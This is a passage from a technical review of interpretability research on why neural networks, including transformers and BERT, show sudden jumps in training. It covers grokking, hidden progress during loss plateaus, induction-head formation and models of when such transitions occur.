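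Their one-layer transformer added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, for example, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every update used all the training pairs, so one epoch (a full pass through the data) was one step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then suddenly rose to nearly 100% as the test loss dropped sharply.

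The trained network adds numbers much as a clock adds hours. Starting from 12, moving the hand forward by 9 hours and then by 5 leaves it at 2.

1. The embedding places each number *a* on a circle, as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how far each step of 1 turns the hand.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two inputs using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
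3. For every possible answer *c*, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when *c* is correct.
4. The network adds up these cosines for five key frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, to get the logit of *c*.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 turns the hand by 14 × 8 = 112 steps out of 113, almost a full circle, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the cosines add up to 1.40 for the same wrong answer and 5 for the right one.

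The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. Cosines at the five key frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of these frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

#### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to examine earlier stages of training. They treated the logits for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves and defined two measures:

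- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key-frequency waves of *a* + *b*, and a constant, remain in the logits. It shows how well the trigonometric circuit would do by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the *training* pairs when the key frequencies are missing. It stays low as long as the network can fit those pairs from memory.

| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
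| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Test loss | Stays high | Stays high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses barely move, but the network comes to rely on the circuit for answers it had memorized. The test loss probably stays high because the memorized part still gives misleading scores on new pairs. If that part puts a wrong answer 10 logits ahead of the right one, and the circuit puts the right one 8 logits ahead, the wrong answer still leads by 2. The restricted loss leaves out the memorized part, so it falls as the circuit grows.

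The clean-up depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs, so weight decay gradually removes the memorized solution. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, these networks did not grok.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from gradual changes rather than a sudden shift. This is convincing for the circuit, which had been forming for 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. But during clean-up, the sum of squared weights falls more sharply, and the weights quickly become concentrated on a few frequencies. This "sudden" phase still lasts 4,600 epochs, more than half as long as circuit formation. It looks abrupt partly because the plots cover all 40,000 epochs of training.

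### A plateau without memorization

Memorization can't explain every plateau. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) mostly trained networks on new random examples at every step, so there was nothing to memorize. Each example was a list of *n* values, each 1 or −1, and the label was the product of *k* of them. The network had to learn which *k* positions mattered.

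For *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A guess with two correct positions and one wrong one predicts the label no better than chance, so there is no partial credit. Most networks showed no visible progress for a long time, and then the error fell rapidly. This looks like a random search that eventually gets lucky, but several results count against that explanation:

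- **Learning time.** On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of *n*, with a larger power for larger *k*. A blind search through the weights would take exponentially longer as *n* grew.
- **No lucky runs.** If each step were an independent guess, 6.7% of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time, or 67,000 runs in a million. In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes.
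- **Starting weights.** Runs with the same initial weights but different examples took similar amounts of time. The timing depended mostly on where training started.
- **Width.** If each neuron were searching independently, adding neurons would keep speeding up the search. In fact, learning times levelled off as the networks got wider.

#### What changed during the plateau

Barak and colleagues trace the hidden progress to a small difference in the gradient, which they call a Fourier gap. They prove that, for suitable starting weights, the average gradient is slightly larger for the positions that matter than for the others. Each batch adds noise, but the noise partly cancels over many steps while the small, consistent push accumulates. Suppose the push is 0.001 per step and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. After 100 steps, the push has moved the weight by 0.1 and the noise has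 typically moved it by 0.5. After 10,000 steps, the push has moved it by 10 and the noise typically by 5.

To measure this, they recorded the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

progress = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

This measure rose during the plateau, and they could clearly distinguish the rise from random drift. Their plots of individual weights show that the loss improved visibly only after the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

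They also analyzed a simplified network exactly. Its output is the product of *k* sums, each over a separate block of inputs with one relevant position. If *k* = 3, all weights start at 1 and the gradient is averaged over all possible data, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to its own square. It therefore follows *w* = 1/(1 − *t*), where *t* is time as a fraction of the time it takes to grow without limit. The irrelevant weights stay at 1. With 100 inputs per block, this gives approximately:

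| Time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 52.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |

The relevant weight doubles in the first half of training, but accuracy rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The weight doubles again between 90% and 95% of the way through training. So the internal change begins long before the jump in accuracy, but it also accelerates, and the jump comes when the weight is changing fastest.

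The error on this task doesn't always plateau. In networks with 1,000 hidden units and a polynomial activation function, it fell steadily from the start.

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure broadly, as anything computed from the state of training that helps predict how much longer the network needs. They point out that a program checking every set of positions in a fixed order also has a progress measure, the number of sets it has checked. Finding a progress measure can therefore rule out a search with no memory of what it has tried, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

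### Syntax in BERT

In language models, some jumps in behaviour do coincide with a sudden internal change. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Some of its heads attend between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure. For each type of relation, they picked the best head and counted how often its strongest attention linked the right two words.

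They tested grammar separately with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher score.

In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, or 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens. The syntactic attention score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise quickly only later, after the loss had fallen further. Learning-rate warmup had ended at step 10,000, so it didn't coincide with either change.

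The attention score also has a threshold, because a link counts only if it is the strongest. A slow rise in attention to the right word could therefore make the score jump. Chen and colleagues report that the transitions remained when they used continuous measures, so the threshold is less likely to be the whole explanation.

#### Suppressing syntactic attention

To test whether grammar depends on these heads, they added a term to the training loss:

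new loss = ordinary loss + λ · (sum of the strongest attention weights between related words)

A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, or 13 billion tokens (printed as 13 million in the paper). GLUE is a set of language tasks on which the researchers trained each model further before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP accuracy |
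|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

Suppression lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. The suppressed model still learned a good deal of grammar, so the average score doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability. They acknowledge that the model eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. The accuracy difference is only about two standard errors, with three runs per condition. The rise in loss from 1.77 to 2.02 is much clearer, with standard errors of 0.01.

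The order of events is better evidence of a link. When Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention temporarily, changing when it emerged, grammatical ability still rose after the attention appeared. However, they acknowledge that the penalty may also have affected other computations that use the same attention.

More syntactic attention did not mean better grammar. Rewarding it left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the other two scores much worse. Across 25 independently trained copies of BERT, the attention score did not correlate with the loss. A researcher could therefore use the score to tell when grammar was about to develop, but not how good it would become.

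The small benefit of brief suppression is less certain. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, so the comparison favours it. The advantage also disappeared with longer training. Suppressing syntactic attention for longer could do lasting damage. The suppressed model's loss dropped at about step 6,000, which they attribute to a competing strategy. Lifting the penalty during that drop produced the worst models, and when it was lifted after the drop, the usual spike in syntactic attention never occurred.

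### When the circuit jumps and accuracy does not

An attention pattern can also appear abruptly after a long period of slow learning. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies chains of lookups such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". Muşat trained a 24-layer transformer with one head per layer on an abstract version with four lookups. After 450 epochs, or 3,600 steps, heads in layers 14 and 21 abruptly formed an induction circuit, which solved the first lookup. Heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 followed in turn, each reusing earlier heads. The result comes from a single model, with checkpoints 80 steps apart.

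Even when attention weights jump, something may have changed gradually underneath, because the weights can rise quickly while the scores behind them rise steadily. Suppose a head chooses among 36 positions and gives 35 of them the same score. The remaining position gets 17% of the attention if its score is 2 higher than the others, and 81% if its score is 5 higher. Whether a researcher sees a jump inside the model therefore depends on what they plot, and plotting the scores as well as the weights would help.

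Circuits can also change abruptly while accuracy rises smoothly. This happened when Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer of their small model several attention heads. Different heads could specialize in different circuits at the same time, so the model no longer had to improve in clear stages.

They found the abrupt changes with three measures of attention:

| Measure | What it adds up or averages |
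|---|---|
| Bigram | The final item's attention to itself |
| Label attention | The final item's total attention to the labels in the prompt |
| Chunk example | Each label's attention to the item it belongs to |

Computing these for each head separately is important because averaging over heads can hide jumps, just as averaging over examples can. If eight heads changed abruptly at eight different times, their average would rise in small steps that could easily be mistaken for a smooth increase. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that large language models may also undergo abrupt circuit changes while their loss curves remain smooth. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from two-layer models.

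### Can a progress measure predict a jump?

A measure that rises before a jump would be most useful if it could warn developers in advance. This is hard because researchers usually design the measure after working out the finished mechanism, then apply it to earlier checkpoints, as Barez and colleagues note in their survey.

Restricted and excluded loss have this problem because both require the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network. Two of their other measures don't need that list, but neither gives a good warning. The Gini coefficient, which measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, rose sharply only during clean-up. The sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, but weights can shrink for many reasons. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen.

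Xu's participation ratio from 2026 is closer to a usable warning, because researchers can compute it during training without knowing the circuit. In Pythia-1B, it was already elevated by the checkpoint where each of three heads formed (an induction head, a previous-token head and an attention sink). But this comparison was made afterwards, on heads whose eventual roles were known. Untrained first-layer heads also have high ratios, which could cause false alarms. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, the four important heads stood out at about step 800, just as the model was learning the task, so the signal gave little or no advance notice.

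Xu also calls the method predictive because it can identify many of the final circuit's heads from early checkpoints. This predicts which heads will matter but not when behaviour will change. Aoyama and colleagues predict when induction heads will form, but they use the batch size and context length rather than anything measured inside the model.

To test the measure fairly, researchers would fix it and its warning threshold using some training runs, then forecast the jump in runs with new seeds before it happens. They would report how early each warning came, how far off the predicted step was and how many warnings were false. They would also need to compare the forecasts with a simple guess based on earlier runs. Nanda and colleagues' networks usually generalized at around epoch 10,000, so someone who guessed epoch 10,000 for the next seed might do quite well without looking inside the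 network.

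## Why a jump happens when it does

For many skills in language models, runs with different seeds jump at quite different times, so the timing of the jump in one run can't be used to predict when the next run will jump. An explanation of sudden jumps therefore has to account for the delay before the jump, and for why the delay is longer in some runs than in others.

### Two weights that help only together

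The simplest model of a plateau has two weights, *a* and *b*, and the loss

L = (1 − ab)² / 2.

The loss is lowest when the product *ab* equals 1. With very small gradient steps, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab),

where *t* is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Each weight learns at a rate proportional to the other, so if both start near zero, both barely move. If they both start at ε, they stay equal, and their product *u* follows a logistic curve:

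du/dt = 2u(1 − u), so u(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/ε² − 1) · e^(−2t)).

Smaller starting weights delay the jump but don't change its shape. The product reaches one half at about *t* = ln(1/ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 6.9 for ε = 0.001. Going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/2, or about 2.2 units of time, whatever ε is. With a learning rate of 0.001, the product would reach one half at step 4,600 or step 6,900, and the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 2,200 steps in both cases.

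Progress during this plateau is hidden, as it was in the networks Barak and colleagues studied. Both weights double about every 0.7 units, but growing from 0.01 to 0.02 doesn't visibly change the loss.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives the same kind of curve for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. The stronger a pattern is in the data, the sooner the network learns it. The two-weight model can represent a rare pattern by multiplying the loss by the share of examples that contain it. If that share is one tenth, the wait and the rise both take ten times as long, whereas starting with smaller weights lengthens only the wait.

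Adding a third weight, so that the loss is (1 − abc)²/2, makes the wait much longer:

| Starting size of each weight | Two weights: halfway at | Three weights: halfway at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 |

The rise from 10% to 90% still takes only about 2 units, so it looks far more abrupt compared with the wait. The timing is also more sensitive to the starting weights. Halving them adds 0.7 units to the wait when there are two weights, but doubles the wait when there are three.

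An induction circuit also has parts that help only in combination. When Singh and colleagues supplied some of these parts from the start, the plateau shortened or disappeared. Likewise, if *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0.01 in the two-weight model, the product reaches one half after about 0.6 units, with no plateau.

The model also shows how the timing can differ between two seeds. If *a* starts at 0.010 and *b* at −0.009, the weights nearly cancel, and one must change sign before their product can become positive. The product then reaches one half at time 7.6, compared with 4.6 when both weights start at 0.01.

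This result depends on the initial weights and the optimizer. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that learning in a linear network follows the S-shaped curve when the layers start in balance, and an exponential curve in other limits. Adam, the optimizer used to train Pythia, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. With exact gradients, this would remove much of the slowdown, because both weights would grow at a steady rate from the start. Noise from small batches can bring some of it back.

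### The same skill at scattered times

Baherwani and colleagues recorded when four skills appeared in ten Pythia training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The skills were copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and the Mary and John task. All the runs with 160 or 410 million parameters eventually learned to copy the string, while some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at widely different training steps.

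If the averages include only successful runs, they understate how slow the small models are. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the scatter to the random initial weights, but the new seeds in PolyPythias also changed the training sequences, so their experiment can't separate the two causes.

Some of the scatter may come from how they dated each skill, which was by the first step at which the right token ranked top. Suppose the right token's logit gains only 0.1 on its closest competitor every 10,000 steps. Two runs that differ by 0.3 logits would then be dated 30,000 steps apart. The runs they plot rise much more steeply, but they would need to check every seed to rule this out.

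Patching the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. On the copying task, two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention, one to a previous-token pattern and the other to a copying pattern.

On the Mary and John task, the illustrated head attends heavily to "John" before the jump and mostly to "Mary", the correct answer, afterwards. Patching its later attention pattern into the earlier model therefore makes the head attend mostly to the answer.

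They also tried to make skills appear earlier by first training some models briefly on artificial sequences such as nested brackets. All the models had 160 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. The extra training tended to make word completion appear earlier, even counting the additional tokens, but did not consistently help with numbered lists. The result is promising but not firm, because they used only four seeds and the timing varied so much.

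### Finding a few positions among many

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed tasks that have one. In one task, a one-layer transformer reads 16 random bits and produces 16 more. Each output bit depends on a different set of three input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model learned another output. During one such drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads switched together from attending almost uniformly to attending to the right input bits for one output. Models with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

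The difficulty depended on both the length of the input and the number of bits that mattered:

- With 8 input bits, the model could learn any version of the task.
- With 16, it struggled most when about half the bits mattered.
- With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them.

The number of possible patterns explains part of this. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16.

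They then added a constant to the attention scores of the right positions. When eight of the 16 bits were relevant, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps with this help, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. This shows that the remaining computation is easy to learn once the model attends to the right positions. But finding the relevant bits is nearly all of the difficulty in this task, which may not be true of a language skill. Barak and colleagues also found plateaus on similar tasks in networks without attention, so a plateau alone doesn't show that attention is the cause.

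In another task, each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, under one of 256 rules that the model had to infer. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the model was biased towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. Changing the number of rules mostly left the plateau's length unchanged, so finding the right cells seems to have caused the delay. However, the number of tokens per batch was fixed, so batches with longer rows contained fewer examples, which may also have slowed learning.

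*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* helps explain why the jump comes later when the context is longer. With *N* items in the context, untrained attention gives each one a weight of about 1/*N*. The learning signal for the output part of the circuit, which passes on the right label, is also proportional to 1/*N*. The signal for the matching part is proportional to 1/*N*², because it depends on a faint trace left by the untrained first layer. Doubling the context length therefore makes the output part take about twice as long to learn, and the complete circuit about four times as long. In this model, the delay comes from the weak signal, not from the size of the starting weights.

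Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads helped on both of their tasks. They suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so more heads have a better chance of finding the right one. This could explain why larger Pythia models learn sooner, but the results are stronger evidence for the benefit of more heads than for the benefit of size in general. Adding layers made the bit task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps.

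### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

If learning times vary and training stops at a fixed step, some runs will finish without the skill. Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of split between runs by training the same model with many different seeds. In one task, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 runs at each model size, and at many sizes the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly.

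This can mislead someone who trains only one model per size. Suppose, for example, that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs would rise in a straight line from 13.5% to 81.5%. With one run per size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and a 41% chance that the score falls at least once as size increases.

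In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that the score jumped between two model sizes with one seed and rose almost linearly with another. Using the same seed number does not give models of different sizes related weights, so each point on these curves is a separate random draw.

Some models were also too small to succeed at all. No one-layer model could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. In the experiments that varied depth, the shallowest models to succeed had three layers, but the majority of runs succeeded only at greater depths. A researcher who does one run per size could easily mistake the size at which success becomes likely for the size at which it becomes possible.

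#### Changing the share of training examples

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether rarity in the training data could cause such a split. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the readout of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model, with random ones, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions.

| Share of exam questions | Result on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
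| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

Random guessing gives 25%, so the jump mostly reflects learning to give a valid multiple-choice answer. With 10% exam questions, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably learned this too. The split in the smaller model remained when the researchers measured loss, so the pass mark did not cause it. Both models had already been trained and most of their weights were intact, so the experiment is more informative about relearning a format than about learning a skill for the first time.

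Runs can also split because two rules fit the training data equally well. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. For "The unicorn that can sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does the unicorn that can sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary verb gives "Can the unicorn that sing does move?". The training questions fitted both rules. When 10% of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs scored 0% on sentences that distinguish the two, and others scored 80% to 100%. A failed run has learned a different rule, and there is no particular reason to expect it to switch later.

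### How much data a copying head needs

Two recent theories replace training time with the amount of data. In Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, the task is to output the previous token at every position in a random sequence. The model has one layer and one head. The theory predicts which attention pattern a Bayesian learner would prefer after *P* training sequences:

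1. Before seeing any data, the learner considers large weights unlikely. With softmax, this favours uniform attention.
2. Possible patterns are mixtures of uniform attention and attention to the previous token.
3. Each mixture has a cost for unlikely weights and a cost for errors. The cost of errors grows with *P*.
4. The preferred mixture is the one with the lowest total cost.

Suppose copying has a penalty 300 units higher than uniform attention because of its larger weights, but reduces error by 1 unit per sequence. Copying is then worse overall with 299 sequences and better with 301. If every mixture of the two is worse than both, the preferred pattern jumps from uniform attention to copying. This resembles the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in singular learning theory.

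In the main example, the jump came at about 300 sequences, and networks trained with Adam closely matched the prediction. For long sequences of *L* tokens, the threshold grows roughly as *L*(ln *L*)². By this rule, going from 25 to 50 tokens would require about three times as many sequences.

The theory also predicts that a model with linear attention, which omits the softmax, first learns to attend evenly to the whole context and then gradually shifts towards copying. Lavie and colleagues confirmed this difference from softmax attention in trained networks. A natural next test would be to train matching language models with each kind of attention and compare how their previous-token heads form.

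They conclude that the jump with softmax comes without warning and is inherently unpredictable from observable quantities. That is too strong a claim about a training run, because the theory compares the preferred solutions for different amounts of data, not the weights a network passes through on the way to one of them. Those weights could change gradually before the attention pattern jumps. One can also calculate the threshold from the theory's own formula.

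### When heads start to do different jobs

In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied how much data a model needs before its heads specialize. They trained a small four-layer BERT model on fixed collections of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long. They hid the same words in each sequence on every pass, so that repeating a sequence did not provide new examples. They did five runs per collection and tested each run at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate text.

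With small collections of training text, the models began to memorize the text early and did not develop attention heads that link grammatically related words. As the collections grew, these heads appeared over a fairly narrow range of sizes. The result held at several learning rates, though the amount of data needed varied with the learning rate because of how the researchers chose the checkpoints.

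This threshold probably can't explain why heads take so long to form in ordinary pretraining. The largest collection contained only 7.7 million tokens, which a Pythia run processes in fewer than four steps. The small BERT model went through the collection about 43 times. If other models need a similar amount of distinct text, they have enough almost immediately, and most of the wait must come from the training process. Other heads may need much more data, especially if they handle rare patterns.

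#### A model with an exact threshold

Catteau and colleagues explain the threshold with a simplified attention layer that must find one informative token among random ones. One part of the token's signal always points in the same direction, and another part randomly changes sign. Two identical heads can learn the constant part, but to use the changing part, one head must attend to the positive version and the other to the negative version.

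Below a certain amount of data, the heads stay the same or differ only because they have fitted noise. Above it, they specialize and the error falls faster. In checkpoint studies, then, two heads with visibly different attention patterns may not have learned different functions.

When there are several signals of different strengths, the model learns the strongest first and needs more data to learn each weaker one. Catteau and colleagues found a similar sequence when they repeated an experiment from *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026). In that experiment, the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, and models trained on larger collections used more of the groups. In BERT, however, the four most common grammatical relations appeared at about the same collection size. Less common relations would be a better test of whether language has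 such an order.

The theory also connects data and time. Let *C* be the curvature that pushes the heads away from their unspecialized state. Under strong simplifying assumptions,

time to specialize ≈ ln(√D / η) / C

data needed per dimension ≈ λ / C

where *D* is the length of a token's vector, η is the size of the starting weights and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Doubling *C* halves both quantities. The time depends on the logarithm of the starting size, as in the two-weight model. For *D* = 5,000 and η = 0.001, it is about 11.2/*C*. The formulas require very small starting weights and a very strong penalty, so they can't provide a date for a real run.

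### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Prediction that would help distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Parts must combine | Supplying one working part shortens the wait for the others |
| The skill is rare in the data | More examples bring the jump forward and make the rise faster |
| The model is searching for a few positions | A bias towards those positions removes the plateau |
| The Bayesian copy-head theory | Copying appears suddenly with softmax and gradually with linear attention |
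| The theory of head specialization | With too little different data, longer training does not help |
| The score creates the jump | The jump disappears in the loss or the logit difference |

The choice of score explains some jumps, but not the abrupt attention changes in Baherwani and colleagues' bit task or the two groups in Zhao and colleagues' loss measurements. With 5% exam questions, groups were visible in the loss but not in accuracy.

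Rarity can explain why one skill comes later than another. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Snell and others, in which training models directly on a task made the ability appear in smaller models. But rarity alone can't explain why ten Pythia runs of the same size learn a skill at different times, since they all train on the same collection. Rarity also affects timing less simply than it does in the two-weight model. Aoyama and colleagues found that more repeated pairs in natural text made prefix matching rise faster without clearly changing when the rise began.

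The explanation with the best evidence is that several parts must combine before a jump can happen. Singh and colleagues tested this by supplying individual parts, and the plateau changed. The search for positions fits well with this explanation, because a head that has not found the right positions passes on only a weak signal, which slows the learning of every part that depends on it. Baherwani and colleagues' attention bias may therefore work by supplying one of the parts.

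In language, longer passages also contain more repetition, so their result on context length does not carry over directly. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that doubling the context length while keeping tokens per batch fixed makes induction heads form after about 16% *fewer* updates.

### From small models to large ones

Mathematical accounts of plateaus often describe a network moving from one saddle point to another. At a saddle point, the slope of the loss is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, as when *a* and *b* are both zero. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds the same ln(1/ε) wait in a simplified attention model. At first, the model's query and key matrices stay about as small as they started while other weights grow.

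However, Gopalani and Hu, in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), note that such results for transformers need special assumptions, such as extremely small starting weights. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has fully established the connection with head specialization in realistic transformers. They add that in controlled settings, many heads can develop induction gradually and add their contributions together, even when the overall change is sharp. A product of two weights is a better model of heads in successive layers that depend on each other than of several heads in one layer performing the same function.

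Evidence on how model size affects timing is mixed. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn sooner, but Tigges and colleagues saw specialized heads form at similar token counts in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Aoyama and colleagues' study, size did not significantly affect when induction heads began to form. These results may be compatible, because a small model could form the right head as early as a larger one but take longer to rank the right token first. Measuring when both events happen in the same PolyPythias runs would test this.

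An experiment on a larger model could also test whether missing parts cause the delay. A researcher could transplant a previous-token head from a late checkpoint of Pythia-1B into an early one, continue training, and record when induction heads form. Control runs would receive an unrelated head from the same late checkpoint. If induction heads formed sooner only with the previous-token head, its absence must have contributed to the delay. If the timing did not change, the previous-token head was probably not the bottleneck, provided that it still worked after the transplant.
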